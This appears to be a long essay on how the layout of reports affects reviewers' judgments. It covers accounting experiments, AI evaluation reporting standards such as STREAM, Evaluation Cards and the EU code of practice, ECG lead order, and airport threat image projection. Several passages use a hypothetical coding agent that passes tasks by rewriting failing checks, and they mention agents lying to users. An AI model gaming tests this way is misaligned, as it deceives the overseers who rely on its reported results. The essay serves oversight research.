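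The statement of changes in equity had a different problem. In a 1997 survey, analysts called it one of the least useful parts of a company's accounts. Hirst and Hopkins suggest this was because analysts had usually heard about its main contents, such as dividends and buybacks, before the accounts came out. *Fair Values, Comprehensive Income Reporting, and Bank Analysts' Risk and Valuation Judgments*, a working paper from a later project, reports their estimate that about half of the analysts who received the figures in that statement didn't process them.

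People can also read a figure but give it too little weight. *Effects of comprehensive-income characteristics on nonprofessional investors' judgments* (Maines and McDaniel, 2000) found that non-professional investors took account of volatile investment gains only when these appeared in a statement of comprehensive income. The layout seemed to affect how much the information counted in their final judgement, but not whether they found it or how they evaluated it. Likewise, a reviewer might understand a description of test tampering but treat it as minor because it was in an appendix.

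### Clarity is different from familiarity

Clarity is how easy a layout is to use for people with equal practice, so in the crossed design a difference in clarity contributes to h, not to the familiarity cost, f. Hirst and Hopkins varied clarity but didn't train anyone on one layout and then switch them to another, so their results can't be used to estimate f.

Familiarity may still have affected the results. Analysts had learned that the statement of changes in equity rarely contained news, so they could reasonably expect little from it until new information started to appear there. Their experience with the format would then have made them more likely to miss that information. The separate statement was new to them because the rule behind it hadn't taken effect, and the accounting researcher Marlys Lipe pointed out that this may have made them pay unusual attention to it. If so, some of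 the benefit might disappear once the statement became routine.

An experiment with a more unusual layout gives better evidence about unfamiliarity. *Identifying Decision Useful Information with the Matrix Format Income Statement* (Tarca, Brown and colleagues, 2007) tested a proposed income statement whose three columns showed changes in the value of things the company already had, everything else, and the total. The researchers randomly gave 477 people either this "matrix" or the usual layout and asked them to find figures in the accounts. Participants received no training in the matrix, and few are likely to have used it before.

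Some questions were about items that the usual income statement already included. Others were about items that it left out and the matrix brought in. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| | Already included: usual layout | Already included: matrix | Brought in: usual layout | Brought in: matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysts | 77.6% | 71.5% | 28.9% | 47.0% |
| Accountants | 76.2% | 77.5% | 33.9% | 52.7% |
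| MBA students | 37.8% | 37.6% | 13.0% | 29.1% |

If an unfamiliar layout lowers scores, the effect should be easiest to see in the items already included, since the professionals were used to finding them in the usual layout. The analysts scored six points lower on these items with the matrix (p = .070), but the accountants scored one point higher. The average loss across both groups was about three points, which could easily be chance. The unfamiliar layout may have lowered scores slightly, but any such loss was much smaller than the gain of 18 or 19 points on the items that the matrix added.

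That gain reflects more than layout, because more items counted as income in the matrix, which changed the correct answers to four of the seven questions about them. Tarca and colleagues tested only whether people could find figures, and someone who finds a figure can still misjudge what it means. They found no sign that the matrix made professionals slower or less confident. They suggest that practice might bring further benefits but didn't test this.

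### Whether expertise reduced the effect

The professionals scored far higher than the students in both layouts, but the clearer layout, the matrix, helped all three groups about equally with the items it brought in.

Specialist knowledge may help analysts more. The analysts in the 1998 experiment were valuing a manufacturer, and Lipe noted that non-specialists might not think investment gains were relevant to that kind of company. These gains are part of a bank's main business, so a bank specialist should look for them in whichever statement they appear.

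The later working paper tested this with 80 analysts who specialised in banks. Each analyst saw figures for one of two banks just after interest rates had risen by half a percentage point. Both banks had lost about $19.2 million on their loans and investments. The safer bank had gained almost as much on the money it owed, because it had borrowed for as long as it had lent. The riskier bank had borrowed for only a year at a time, and its overall loss was about $12.1 million. None of these gains or losses affected either bank's net income for the year.

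The specialists' average valuations did not differ detectably when losses on investments appeared in the statement of changes in equity ($13.00) or in a separate statement ($13.49). They had probably had the most practice with the statement of changes in equity, since 80 of the 100 largest US banks used it in 1999, but they did no worse with the separate statement. This suggests that expertise protects people from a change of layout.

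But the specialists didn't do well with either layout. Averaged over both, they valued the riskier bank at $12.86 and the safer one at $13.69, a difference that could be due to chance. If they hardly distinguished between the banks in their usual layout, a new layout couldn't have reduced their accuracy much.

A third layout put all the gains and losses into the separate statement, instead of leaving some of them in the notes. The analysts now valued the riskier bank at $11.25 and the safer one at $14.10. They had the same information as before, but the bank had already added up the gains and losses. The published version of the study, *Fair values, income measurement, and bank analysts' risk and valuation judgments* (Hirst, Hopkins and Wahlen, 2004), concluded that notes are no substitute for including gains and losses in the statements, even for specialists. The working paper's evidence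 for this improvement in valuations was weak, though (p = .069, again apparently one-sided).

The two versions of the study also differ on whether the specialists noticed the risk. In the working paper, they rated the riskier bank as a riskier investment even when some of the figures were in the notes, but didn't reflect this in their valuations. According to the published abstract, the specialists distinguished between the banks in their risk ratings and valuations only when they had the full statement. If the working paper is right, asking reviewers whether they noticed a problem wouldn't show whether they had allowed for it in their decision.

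### From the experiment to the 2011 rule

In 1996 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US accounting rules, proposed the clearer layout, with comprehensive income reported in a statement of financial performance. After strong opposition, the final rule of 1997 also allowed companies to report it in the statement of changes in equity, and most chose that option.

In June 2011, FASB (2011) removed this option and required companies to use either one continuous statement or two consecutive ones. UT Austin News says that the 1998 study helped to inform the change, and quotes Hirst as seeing "a direct link" between them. That may be right, but the source is Hirst's own university. FASB's chair, Leslie Seidman, instead attributed the change to investors' requests for the information to be more prominent.

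Part of the new rule required companies to show separately the gains that moved from other comprehensive income into net income, the entry that would reveal a timed sale. Journal of Accountancy reported that FASB had deferred this requirement, and FASB's *Comprehensive Income (Topic 220)* later replaced it with a different one. A still later rule put gains on shares straight into net income, whether or not the company had sold them. Yang's *Essay on Capital Market Reactions to a New Accounting Standard Update* explains that this reduced companies' ability to smooth their earnings. Because this rule changes what net income includes, it doesn't depend on analysts noticing anything.

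The 2011 rule let companies report comprehensive income in either one continuous statement or two, and this choice may matter too, at least for non-professionals. *The effects of comprehensive income on investors' judgments* (Du, Stevens and McEnroe, 2015) found that 94 graduate students gave other comprehensive income more weight when companies used one statement than when they used two.

Outside experiments, it's less clear that better placement helps. *The location of comprehensive income reporting*, a study of companies under international rules, found that moving these items into a statement of comprehensive income brought no improvement for analysts or share prices. Perhaps enough investors had already found the figures in the old location. A share price reflects the judgement of many people, so it can be accurate even if most of them miss something. A decision about a model's safety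 may depend on a handful of reviewers, whose mistakes are less likely to cancel out.

### When the party under review chooses the layout

Companies evidently believed that the layout of their financial statements affects how analysts judge them. Yen, Hirst and Hopkins (2007), in *A Content Analysis of the Comprehensive Income Exposure Draft Comment Letters*, read 278 letters about the 1996 proposal, most of them from companies and banks. Of these, 77% opposed the proposal outright and 5% fully supported it, although it wouldn't have changed anyone's net income. The most common argument, in 73% of the letters, was that a second income figure would confuse readers. In addition, 64% of the letters opposed showing comprehensive income per share, which any reader could calculate with one division.

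Some companies may have chosen where to report other comprehensive income in order to hide bad news. Tarca and colleagues cite a study in which companies with negative other comprehensive income were almost twice as likely to put it in the statement of changes in equity. In another, insurers that tended to manage their earnings were more likely to put it there. The working paper on banks found no such pattern. In 1998, the banks that used the clearer statement had slightly worse figures to report, relative to their net income, than the banks that didn't.

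An AI developer that writes its own model report is in a similar position, unless a reporting standard limits its choices. Suppose a coding agent completes 184 of 200 tasks, but 3 of those 184 succeeded only because the agent rewrote a failing check. The developer could put "92% of tasks completed" in the main table and mention the three cases in an appendix. Every number would be correct, but a reviewer who has learned that the appendices are mostly routine might never see the three cases, just as analysts overlooked gains in a statement they rarely found useful. The developer may not intend this and may simply think that most readers want the success rate.

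The parallel is weakest where accounting has a common measure. Gains, losses and income are all in dollars, so a company can show exactly how net income relates to comprehensive income, and an analyst can check the sum. Nobody can add three cases of tampering to a score on a hacking test and get a total amount of danger. Without a common measure, it is harder to write a single clear statement for a model report, but reviewers may also be less likely to fix on one number, as the analysts did with net income.

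A developer can also leave out a test, and no layout can make up for that. In the experiments, by contrast, every analyst had enough information to work out the gains. But reviewers may have an advantage, because some can question the developer or ask for transcripts, while the analysts had only the documents mailed to them.

Hirst and Hopkins's method would still work for model reports. Researchers could write two reports from the same test results, one with the tampering in the main table and one with it in an appendix, and give each to a different group of reviewers. Any consistent difference between the groups' safety ratings would be an error caused by the layout, even if nobody knew how dangerous the model was. To measure the effect of familiarity as well, half of each group could first practise on reports that always put tampering in the main table, and the other half on reports that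 always put it in an appendix.

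## Reporting standards for AI evaluations

Most of the main reporting schemes for AI evaluations are content standards, which specify what a report must disclose. Under the main schemes, a developer could still put three cases of test tampering in an appendix. A layout standard specifies where and how the information appears. The 2011 US accounting rule was mostly a layout standard, because it restricted where companies could report comprehensive income.

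A content standard, which sets what a report should include, helps reviewers who would otherwise lack a fact they need. But if every developer puts that fact in a different place, someone who reads reports from several developers may never see one format often enough to become practiced at reading it. A standard for layout could solve that problem, but a familiar layout doesn't help if the report omits the fact.

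### How STREAM works

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a content standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It applies to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. There are 28 criteria in six categories:

| Category | Criteria | Example of what a report must state |
|---|---|---|
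| Threat relevance | 3 | What score would suggest that the model lacks a dangerous ability |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | How many questions the model answered |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which safeguards were active during the test |
| Model performance | 3 | How uncertain the score is |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts scored, or why there is no comparison with them |
| Results interpretation | 5 | How long staff had to consider the results before release |

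(Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, for example by improving the prompts or giving it tools.)

A test doesn't normally have to meet all 28 criteria. Some apply only if people graded the answers, others only if a model did, and the baseline criteria depend on whether human experts also took the test. Most tests therefore have to meet between 19 and 23.

Each criterion has a minimum level, worth half a point, and a full-credit level, worth one point. McCaslin and colleagues think a report must earn full credit on every criterion to give outsiders enough information to scrutinise its tests. Developers can leave out sensitive details without losing points if they share them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body vouches for them in the report.

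A high score doesn't mean that the model is safe or even that the tests were well designed. A bad test can earn full credit if the developer describes it thoroughly.

Three of STREAM's authors each drafted a version, building on an earlier checklist by one of their co-authors, and then merged the drafts. They asked for comments from 23 outside experts in governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. They changed or dropped criteria that people considered too sensitive to publish, and adjusted others after AI companies and outside evaluators commented on the workload. These changes probably make developers more willing to use STREAM, but the process also gave the companies that would have to meet the standard a say in how strict it is.

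### A good entry, a bad entry and the template

One criterion is that a report should include an example question and answer from each test. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described the topic of a private 33-question test about biological weapons but gave no sample question, so the entry for that test gets no credit on this criterion. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that a reader therefore can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure.

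McCaslin and colleagues invented an entry that earns full credit. It contains a question about modifying a pathogen and a high-scoring answer, with the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps removed. It also includes the question's difficulty, which is in the 54th percentile, and a statement that its level of technical detail is typical of the test. Without this information, the entry would earn only half a point, because the reader wouldn't know whether the developer had picked an unusually easy question. Even with most of the answer missing, a reader can see that the test requires a long written procedure rather than factual recall.

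Every criterion has an invented example like this, and there is also a three-page template made up largely of sentences with blanks. The first part is for details that apply to all the tests, such as the model version and the developer's conclusion about risk. The second part, which the developer repeats for each test, has the scores. A reviewer who reads in order therefore learns the developer's conclusion before seeing any results. This might influence how they interpret the results, much as a scanner's verdict might influence someone labelling a transcript.

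McCaslin and colleagues offer the template only for convenience and tell evaluators to change it or use their own structure, so it is not a layout standard. The criteria do contain a few layout rules. For example, all the required information must be in one document, and to earn full credit a developer must give its scores in the text, a table or a clearly labelled graph. These rules prevent the worst ways of hiding information, but developers could presumably still put it in an appendix.

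### How published reports compare with STREAM

Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out before STREAM, so the companies couldn't have been trying to follow it. Two analysts separately graded most of the tests and settled disagreements with the help of a third. The companies then had a chance to object.

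Of the 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one report for at least one test, and 16 were at least partly met. (The total is 23 instead of 28, apparently because some criteria are alternatives.) No report even partly met the other seven, which included the example question, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

Scores for individual tests were much lower than these combined figures. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. The highest score for any test was 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. A reviewer reading all three would have found different facts missing from each, which is a bigger problem than an unfamiliar layout.

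Facts missing from a report can change what a reader concludes. The o3 report included a virology test in which the model picks a single answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only the report would have seen no improvement on the test. SecureBio published its recommendation after the report, so OpenAI probably could not have mentioned it, and the two versions also had slightly different questions. Still, this shows why a report should state exactly which version of a test the developer used and what that version might miss.

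The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and roughly the same on the other three. They acknowledge that the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did, so the comparison on that test favors the model.

These results are more than a year old and cover some of the most detailed reports available at the time, so they can't be taken as typical of the industry. All three analysts helped write STREAM, and they think reasonable people could disagree with some of their grades. An independent group should repeat the exercise with current reports.

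### One record and several views

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, built a system that stores the facts about a test separately from the page that displays them. (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, had made a different proposal with a confusingly similar name, for concise evaluation summaries.)

The system combines descriptions of benchmarks, records of individual test runs, and catalogues of models. The combined record has fields for what a benchmark is meant to measure, its known limitations, how the evaluator scored it, who reported the result, and the model's settings during the test. Reuel and colleagues chose the fields after reviewing 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewing 10 or 12 people who produce or use evaluations (the paper gives both numbers).

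Each score also has a five-level address, which gives the benchmark family, the organisation's collection of tests, the particular benchmark, the set of questions within it, and the scoring rule. If someone claims that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH", a reader can see from the address that the score is for accuracy on the advanced questions. Two scores that share the name "MATH" but come from different questions get different addresses.

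Readers see the record in one of two views. The research view is for people who want the methods and settings. The summary view, which is the default, is for regulators and other readers with less time or technical knowledge, and it uses ordinary sentences. Here is how one record for the coding agent could appear in both. Everything is invented except the summary sentence about prompting, which is the system's own wording:

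| Stored in the record | Research view | Summary view |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed: 184 of 200 | Completion rate 0.92, n = 200 | The agent completed 184 of its 200 tasks. |
| Completed by tampering: 3 | Tampering count: 3 | Three of these succeeded only because the agent rewrote a check. |
| Temperature: blank | Missing field: temperature | How this model was prompted during testing is not documented. |
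| Reported by: developer | First-party | The developer reported this result itself. |

(Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.)

Switching views is a true format shift for the first two rows but not for the third, because a reader can't tell from the summary alone which setting is missing. To change only the format, a designer would have to keep every fact in both views, which would make the summary longer and defeat some of its purpose.

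The same record could also feed a spreadsheet or a bar chart. An organisation could let each reviewer keep the format they trained on, or rotate reviewers through several, without anyone copying numbers by hand. A crossed design would also be much easier to run, since software could produce both formats for every case.

### What the cards cover

The system covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (the body of the paper gives 101,955). It warns readers when a result lacks the settings needed to repeat the test, when documentation is incomplete, and when scores may not be comparable. It also shows whether the developer or someone else reported each result.

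Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results (distinct combinations of model, benchmark and scoring path) lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outside evaluators had reported on, the developers supplied none of these settings and the outside evaluators supplied an average of 16.6%.

The warning appears on 96.5% of results. That is a useful criticism of the industry, but it means the warning does little to help a reviewer tell trustworthy results from the rest, and people will probably learn to ignore it. A warning about the few settings that matter most for a particular test might work better.

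The figures on documentation look even worse, but they reflect gaps in the database as well as gaps in what benchmark designers publish. The median benchmark has only 10.7% of the expected information. The system had a matching description for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark almost certainly lacks one. Some of the missing information may be in papers the software hasn't processed.

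Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. In 94 of the 181 groups of scores where several organisations had measured the same thing, the scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold. The threshold ignores chance variation, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but a reviewer who has only one organisation's score shouldn't treat it as exact.

### Official guidance and legal duties

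Canada's AI safety institute sets out broad principles in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's innovation department, ISED. Evaluators should at least disclose the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limitations, and any conflicts of interest. The guidance also recommends confidence intervals for almost every score. For example, a model that gets 83 out of 100 questions right has a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%, so it may not really be worse than a model that gets 87 right.

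This standard concerns a report's content, which depends on who is reading. The public gets enough to understand the results, governments and other trusted bodies can get more sensitive information, and developers may need full details of the weaknesses that testers found. Two reviewers could therefore disagree about a model because they read different facts, and changing the layout would not resolve their disagreement.

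The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight. Companies don't have to sign it and can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will assume that a company following the code is complying with the Act.

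The code's safety chapter (European Commission, 2025) applies to providers of the most advanced models. Before putting a model on the market, those that sign it must write a "Model Report" explaining why they consider the risks acceptable, what would undermine that judgement, how they tested the model, and what they found. They must also include any available reports from outside evaluators. Other information to include is, for example, whether the model's reasoning text has become harder for people to read.

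Companies also have to supply at least five random samples of what the model read and wrote in each relevant evaluation. Five samples can easily miss a rare problem. If 3 of 200 runs involved tampering, five runs chosen at random would have only about a 7% chance of including one of them. The company must also provide any transcript that "materially" helps to explain a serious risk, but the company decides which transcripts do. The EU's AI Office can ask for more samples, though it would first have to suspect a problem.

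The AI Office receives the full report, except for anything national security law requires the company to remove. The public gets a summary at most. Neither version has a required layout. The code's separate transparency chapter comes closer to setting one, because the European Commission provides a Model Documentation Form with it.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It can also run its own evaluations and request corrective measures.

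*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that access to documents may not be enough. Companies decide for themselves what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and the paper says that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy to make such choices visible without dictating them. The point about definitions is fair, but the claim about disclosure is too strong for companies that signed the code. They have to describe how they decided to proceed with a model and keep records of other key decisions in case the Office asks. A taxonomy might still make those explanations easier to compare.

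US states have laws on advanced AI, such as California's SB-53, which METR (2025) mentions in a sample safety framework for developers. A state law would count as a layout standard only if it prescribed the form or order of the information as well as the topics to cover.

The schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | What it covers | Rules about layout |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM criteria | 28 detailed criteria for chemical and biological benchmarks | A few, such as keeping everything in one document |
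| STREAM template | The same information | A set order and wording, but optional |
| Evaluation Cards | A common set of fields, which evaluators may leave blank | Two standard views of each record |
| Canadian guidance | Broad principles, with detail that varies by audience | None |
| EU safety chapter | A long list of contents for companies that sign | None |
| EU documentation form | Information about the model | A form |

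### Testing whether readers judge better

Neither STREAM nor Evaluation Cards comes with a published test of whether it helps readers reach more accurate conclusions. McCaslin and colleagues had five people score two model reports using a draft of STREAM, then clarified the draft's wording. This checked whether different people would grade the same report similarly, but people who agree on what a report contains can still misjudge the model.

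Reuel and colleagues report that their interviewees were mostly positive about the cards. One said they were better than any other way of reviewing evaluation results, and another said they saved a huge amount of time. This evidence is encouraging but weak, since the interviewees were talking to the people who built the system. More systematic usability studies are planned.

The virology test would be a good starting point for an experiment. Researchers could give half of a group the original entry for o3 and the other half an entry that explained the limits of the single-answer version. Both groups would then rate their confidence that o3 was no better than o1. The later results on the harder version suggest that this confidence should be low, so readers of the fuller entry should be less confident than the others. If they weren't, the extra disclosure would have had little value for that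 judgement, however many points it earned.

That experiment varies the content. To test layout, researchers could keep a full set of STREAM entries fixed and move the developer's conclusion from the beginning to the end. They should include reports with both sound and unsound conclusions to measure evaluators' sensitivity separately from their response threshold.

### The case against standardising early

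The main objection to standards at this stage is that they can entrench immature methods. A template defines which questions matter, and in a new field nobody can be sure it has the right ones. STREAM covers benchmarks, for example, but notes that models are getting close to the maximum score on many of them. It also says that studies measuring how much a model helps real people with a task can be harder and more realistic. STREAM doesn't fully cover those studies, so a developer in a hurry might focus on the benchmark entries that earn points and neglect more informative work.

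ISED considers templates useful and expects them to become more common, but it also warns that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming or limit innovation. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent empty compliance by replacing vague questions with specific ones, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. This makes it harder to earn points with empty language, but developers could still choose tests because they are easy to document.

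A standard for what reports must contain can leave the evaluation method open. A developer that invents a better way to elicit a model's abilities can satisfy STREAM by describing it. Facts such as the model version, the number of questions and the uncertainty of a score will probably be useful whatever methods people adopt later. The field seems to gain little by letting developers omit them until the science matures, and the three reports from 2025 show the downside of waiting.

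Standards can also change, and STREAM is explicitly a first version. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU's *Safety & Security Chapter* recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases, in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text. Two years is a long time in AI, though. The models that the chairs named as the most advanced in July 2025 have all been superseded already.

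Evaluation Cards avoid some of the problem by letting evaluators leave fields blank and showing the gaps without giving a grade. Reuel and colleagues argue that long forms and checklists have rarely caught on because they make people enter the same information repeatedly, so their software collects as much as it can from existing sources. But allowing blanks also lets a developer leave out an embarrassing fact with no penalty beyond a visible gap, and nearly every result has gaps.

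These replies are weaker when applied to layout standards. A developer can add a sentence about a new method to almost any report, but moving everything to a new template may make the report harder for reviewers to use because they don't know the layout. Storing the facts separately from the layout makes the change easier for the people who produce reports, but reviewers still have to learn the new template.

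The list of fields can also become outdated. If nobody had thought of test tampering when designing the coding agent's record, it would have had no field for the three cases, and neither view could have shown them. Reuel and colleagues have a process for proposing new fields, but someone has to notice the tampering first, probably by reading the transcripts.

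## Whether to fix, rotate or mix review formats

A team will probably have to replace even a good layout one day, perhaps because a supplier discontinues its log viewer or a regulator introduces a new template. Before then, the team can decide how much its reviewers see of other layouts.

One policy is to use a single layout for everything. Reviewers keep every cue they have learned, and they can easily compare this month's cases with last year's. But the team may have chosen the wrong layout, and replacing it gets harder as more people learn it.

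Another option is planned rotation, in which reviewers alternate between two or more layouts when judging real cases. A coding agent's log might appear as a scrolling list one week and as a branching tree the next. A cue such as "failures are in the last column" stops working when the layout changes, so reviewers should learn to rely on what the agent did. However, they make some real decisions every week in a layout they know less well, and the benefit depends on their skill carrying over to a layout that may not exist yet.

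Under a mixed policy, reviewers use one layout for daily work and regularly practice in others on cases whose answers the team already knows. They then never have to judge a real case in a less familiar layout. But practice takes time away from real cases, and a few hours a year may be too little to help.

Nobody seems to have compared these policies with AI safety reviewers.

### The electrocardiogram's customary order

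The electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, has a layout that stayed fixed for decades. Six of its tracings, called the limb leads, record that activity from different angles. Printouts in most countries show them in the order I, II, III, aVR, aVL, aVF, although their order around the body is aVL, I, II, aVF, III, aVR.

Lindow, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Why complicate an important task?*, trace the customary order of the ECG limb leads to history. Einthoven introduced the first three at the beginning of the twentieth century, and Goldberger added the other three in the 1940s. To show how odd the result is, they cut an X-ray of a broken ankle into six strips and reassembled them in the wrong order.

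Li, Banarsee and colleagues (2018), in *Orderly display of limb lead ECGs raises Chinese intern's diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether the anatomical order is easier to learn. This is a true format shift, because only the order of the tracings changes. The researchers randomly assigned 147 fifth-year medical students to one order or the other and taught both groups the same lesson. The students judged the same eight ECGs before the lesson and a week after it, deciding whether the heart's electrical axis (the average direction of its signal) was normal or had shifted to the left or right.

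Before the lesson, both groups were close to guessing, at 33% and 36%. Afterwards, students with the customary order got 68.9% right and students with the anatomical order got 78.65%. (The abstract gives 76.65%, but the published p-value of .012 fits the higher figure.) Both groups took about five minutes.

The gain is less than one extra ECG out of eight, on a task where the anatomical order should help most. It also doesn't show how much switching to an unfamiliar order hurts performance. The students had all read ECGs before, presumably in the customary order, but their first scores were so low that they had hardly any skill to lose. A cardiologist with twenty years of practice might do worse with the new order for a while, but the study included no one with that experience.

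Lindow and colleagues think the customary order of ECG leads has most likely lasted because of tradition and technical difficulties. The technical difficulties have gone, since software can now draw the leads in any order. But many doctors would have to work to adapt, and they would find it harder to compare a new ECG with a patient's old ones unless the software could switch between layouts. Mammogram readers had the same problem with old films. Sweden changed to a version of the anatomical order in the 1970s, and American guidelines have accepted it as an alternative since 2009, but few other countries have followed.

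In their article, they argue for the change but acknowledge that evidence is still lacking on how the new order affects treatment decisions for heart attacks. So doctors who keep the old order aren't being unreasonable. Students who haven't learned either order have the most to gain, but the doctors who are already good at the old one would have to make the effort, and they probably choose which order to use.

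People who always see the same layout may also learn to skip parts of it. On an ECG, the lead aVR looks very different from the other five limb leads, and doctors often ignore it. In one test that Lindow's team describes, 35 people at an international scientific meeting on electrocardiography interpreted five ECGs in which aVR was upside down, and most of them didn't notice. We can't tell whether the customary order of the leads caused this, but it suggests that long practice with a layout may not make people read all of it.

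An AI safety team should compare a few layouts before fixing one. The comparison takes little effort while nobody has much practice, and the chosen layout could still be in use after everyone who chose it has left.

### What varied practice costs and gains

The argument for rotating formats draws on research on varied practice, which often finds that variety slows people down at first but helps them later. For example, *Enhancing task-demands disrupts learning but enhances transfer gains in short-term task-switching training* reports an experiment in which people practised switching between simple tasks. Those whose rules and materials kept changing improved less during practice than those who repeated the same ones, but they gained more on new tasks.

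Something similar happens with pictures. In *The Transfer of Object Learning after Training with Multiple Exemplars*, people spent several days learning to recognise objects, seeing one example of some and four examples of others. Training with four examples carried over better to new examples.

If rotation works the same way, reviewers' scores should dip at first, and a manager who looked only at the first month would wrongly conclude that it had failed. But these experiments varied the content rather than the layout, so their results may not apply to rotating layouts.

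Experiments with faulty computer mice suggest that this difference matters. According to *Training principles to advance expertise*, people who practised with several faulty mice, such as one that reversed vertical movements and one that reversed movements in both directions, were no better prepared for a mouse with a new fault. People who practised moving one faulty mouse to many different targets did get better at moving it to new ones.

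Switching to a new log viewer seems more like switching to a new faulty mouse than to a new target. A reviewer who reads about many kinds of misconduct in one viewer is already getting the kind of variety that helped with the mouse, and adding a second viewer might not prepare them for a third. Moving a mouse is very different from reading a log, so the comparison is only a reason to doubt that a second viewer would help.

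Varied practice also fairly often fails to beat constant practice in studies of movement. *Relationship between skill training and skill transfer* tested it on a two-handed task and found evidence against any advantage on new tasks. It lists three earlier papers in which constant practice did better and four that found no difference. *Search of Individually Optimal Movement Solutions in Sport*, an editorial, describes a meta-analysis of a method that varies many parts of an exercise at once. The average results looked promising, but the studies were so few, small and prone to bias that the reviewers thought it premature to say whether the method works.

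Fewer studies test people who are already skilled. *Effects of variability of practice in music* reports a pilot study of fast hand movements in pianists. Some practised only the movement they would be tested on, while others spent a quarter of their time on it and the rest on variations. Both approaches gave similar results overall. But in the final test, the pianists who had practised variations made more errors on a new movement than on the original one, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The study is weak evidence, because nobody's error rate measurably improved in the single session.

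In the best-known study of working professionals, *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), Casner, Geven and Williams tested eighteen active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. All eighteen responded correctly when the emergencies matched the ones in their training, but they frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came up in situations that differed from training.

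This large loss followed a change that went beyond presentation. In a standard drill, pilots know what is coming and when. In the second test they also had to notice that something was wrong and work out what it was, possibly while startled. Geven's explanation is that ordinary drills give pilots no practice at recognising an emergency in the many forms it can take.

Varied training seems to help with that. In a short simulator experiment with twenty airline pilots, those whose practice with failures had been varied and unpredictable coped much better with a surprise than those whose practice had been predictable. Again, the experiment varied only the events, not the cockpit.

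The evidence supports varying the cases more than varying the layout. A team that always uses the same viewer can still train its reviewers on tampering early in a log, late in a log, or in a file they would be unlikely to check, without telling them which logs contain a problem.

In *The effect of enhanced variability after performance stabilization through constant practice*, people practised a task one way until their performance was stable, and then the researchers introduced variation. Everyone did worse while the variation lasted. If reviewers respond similarly, it makes sense for a mixed policy to have them practise other layouts on old cases, where a miss does no harm.

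### Known threats in real luggage

Airports already mix known cases into daily work. Real bombs are so rare that a screener may never see one, and people tend to miss things they hardly ever see. Threat image projection (TIP) addresses this by adding a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners who flag the bag get a message that the threat was artificial, and those who pass it get a message that they missed one.

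*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that airports also use the results to measure performance. At many airports, screeners who catch too few projected threats must take extra training and pass a test before they can go back to work.

There is some evidence that inserted cases improve detection directly. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. When they scattered 50 extra displays through the task, all containing a T and followed by feedback, the students found more of the other Ts. False alarms didn't noticeably increase, but they were so rare throughout that a slightly greater willingness to report a T would have been hard to detect.

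In a second experiment, where the students looked for either a T or an O, the benefit was limited to the type of target inserted. Students who saw only inserted Ts got better at finding Ts but not Os, and vice versa. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that this was because students looked first at shapes that resembled the target they had seen most often, not because they inspected more of the display.

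The same thing could easily happen to professional reviewers, although they differ from students searching for letters. If a team's inserted logs all showed an agent tampering with a check, its reviewers might get better at spotting tampering but no better at spotting an agent that lies to its user.

The inserted threats also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images from a European airport. After a correction for how the images were chosen, 34% looked unrealistic. Sometimes the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In other images it was somewhere no terrorist would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, compared with 8% of those with the threat inside a bag.

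Screeners at that airport caught 88% of projected threats. They would probably catch fewer real ones, since the unrealistic images should be easier to spot. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, because people who do well on projected threats also tend to do well on a certification test.

### Recurrent training in Europe

European Union rules allow two ways of keeping X-ray screeners in practice. Screeners can spend at least six hours in every six months on image training and tests, in a classroom or on a computer. Or they can train on the job with TIP, if they use TIP equipment for at least a third of their working hours and its library has at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different threats. Either way, the standard libraries must show each threat in various orientations. An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025), says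 training should preferably be spread evenly over each six months.

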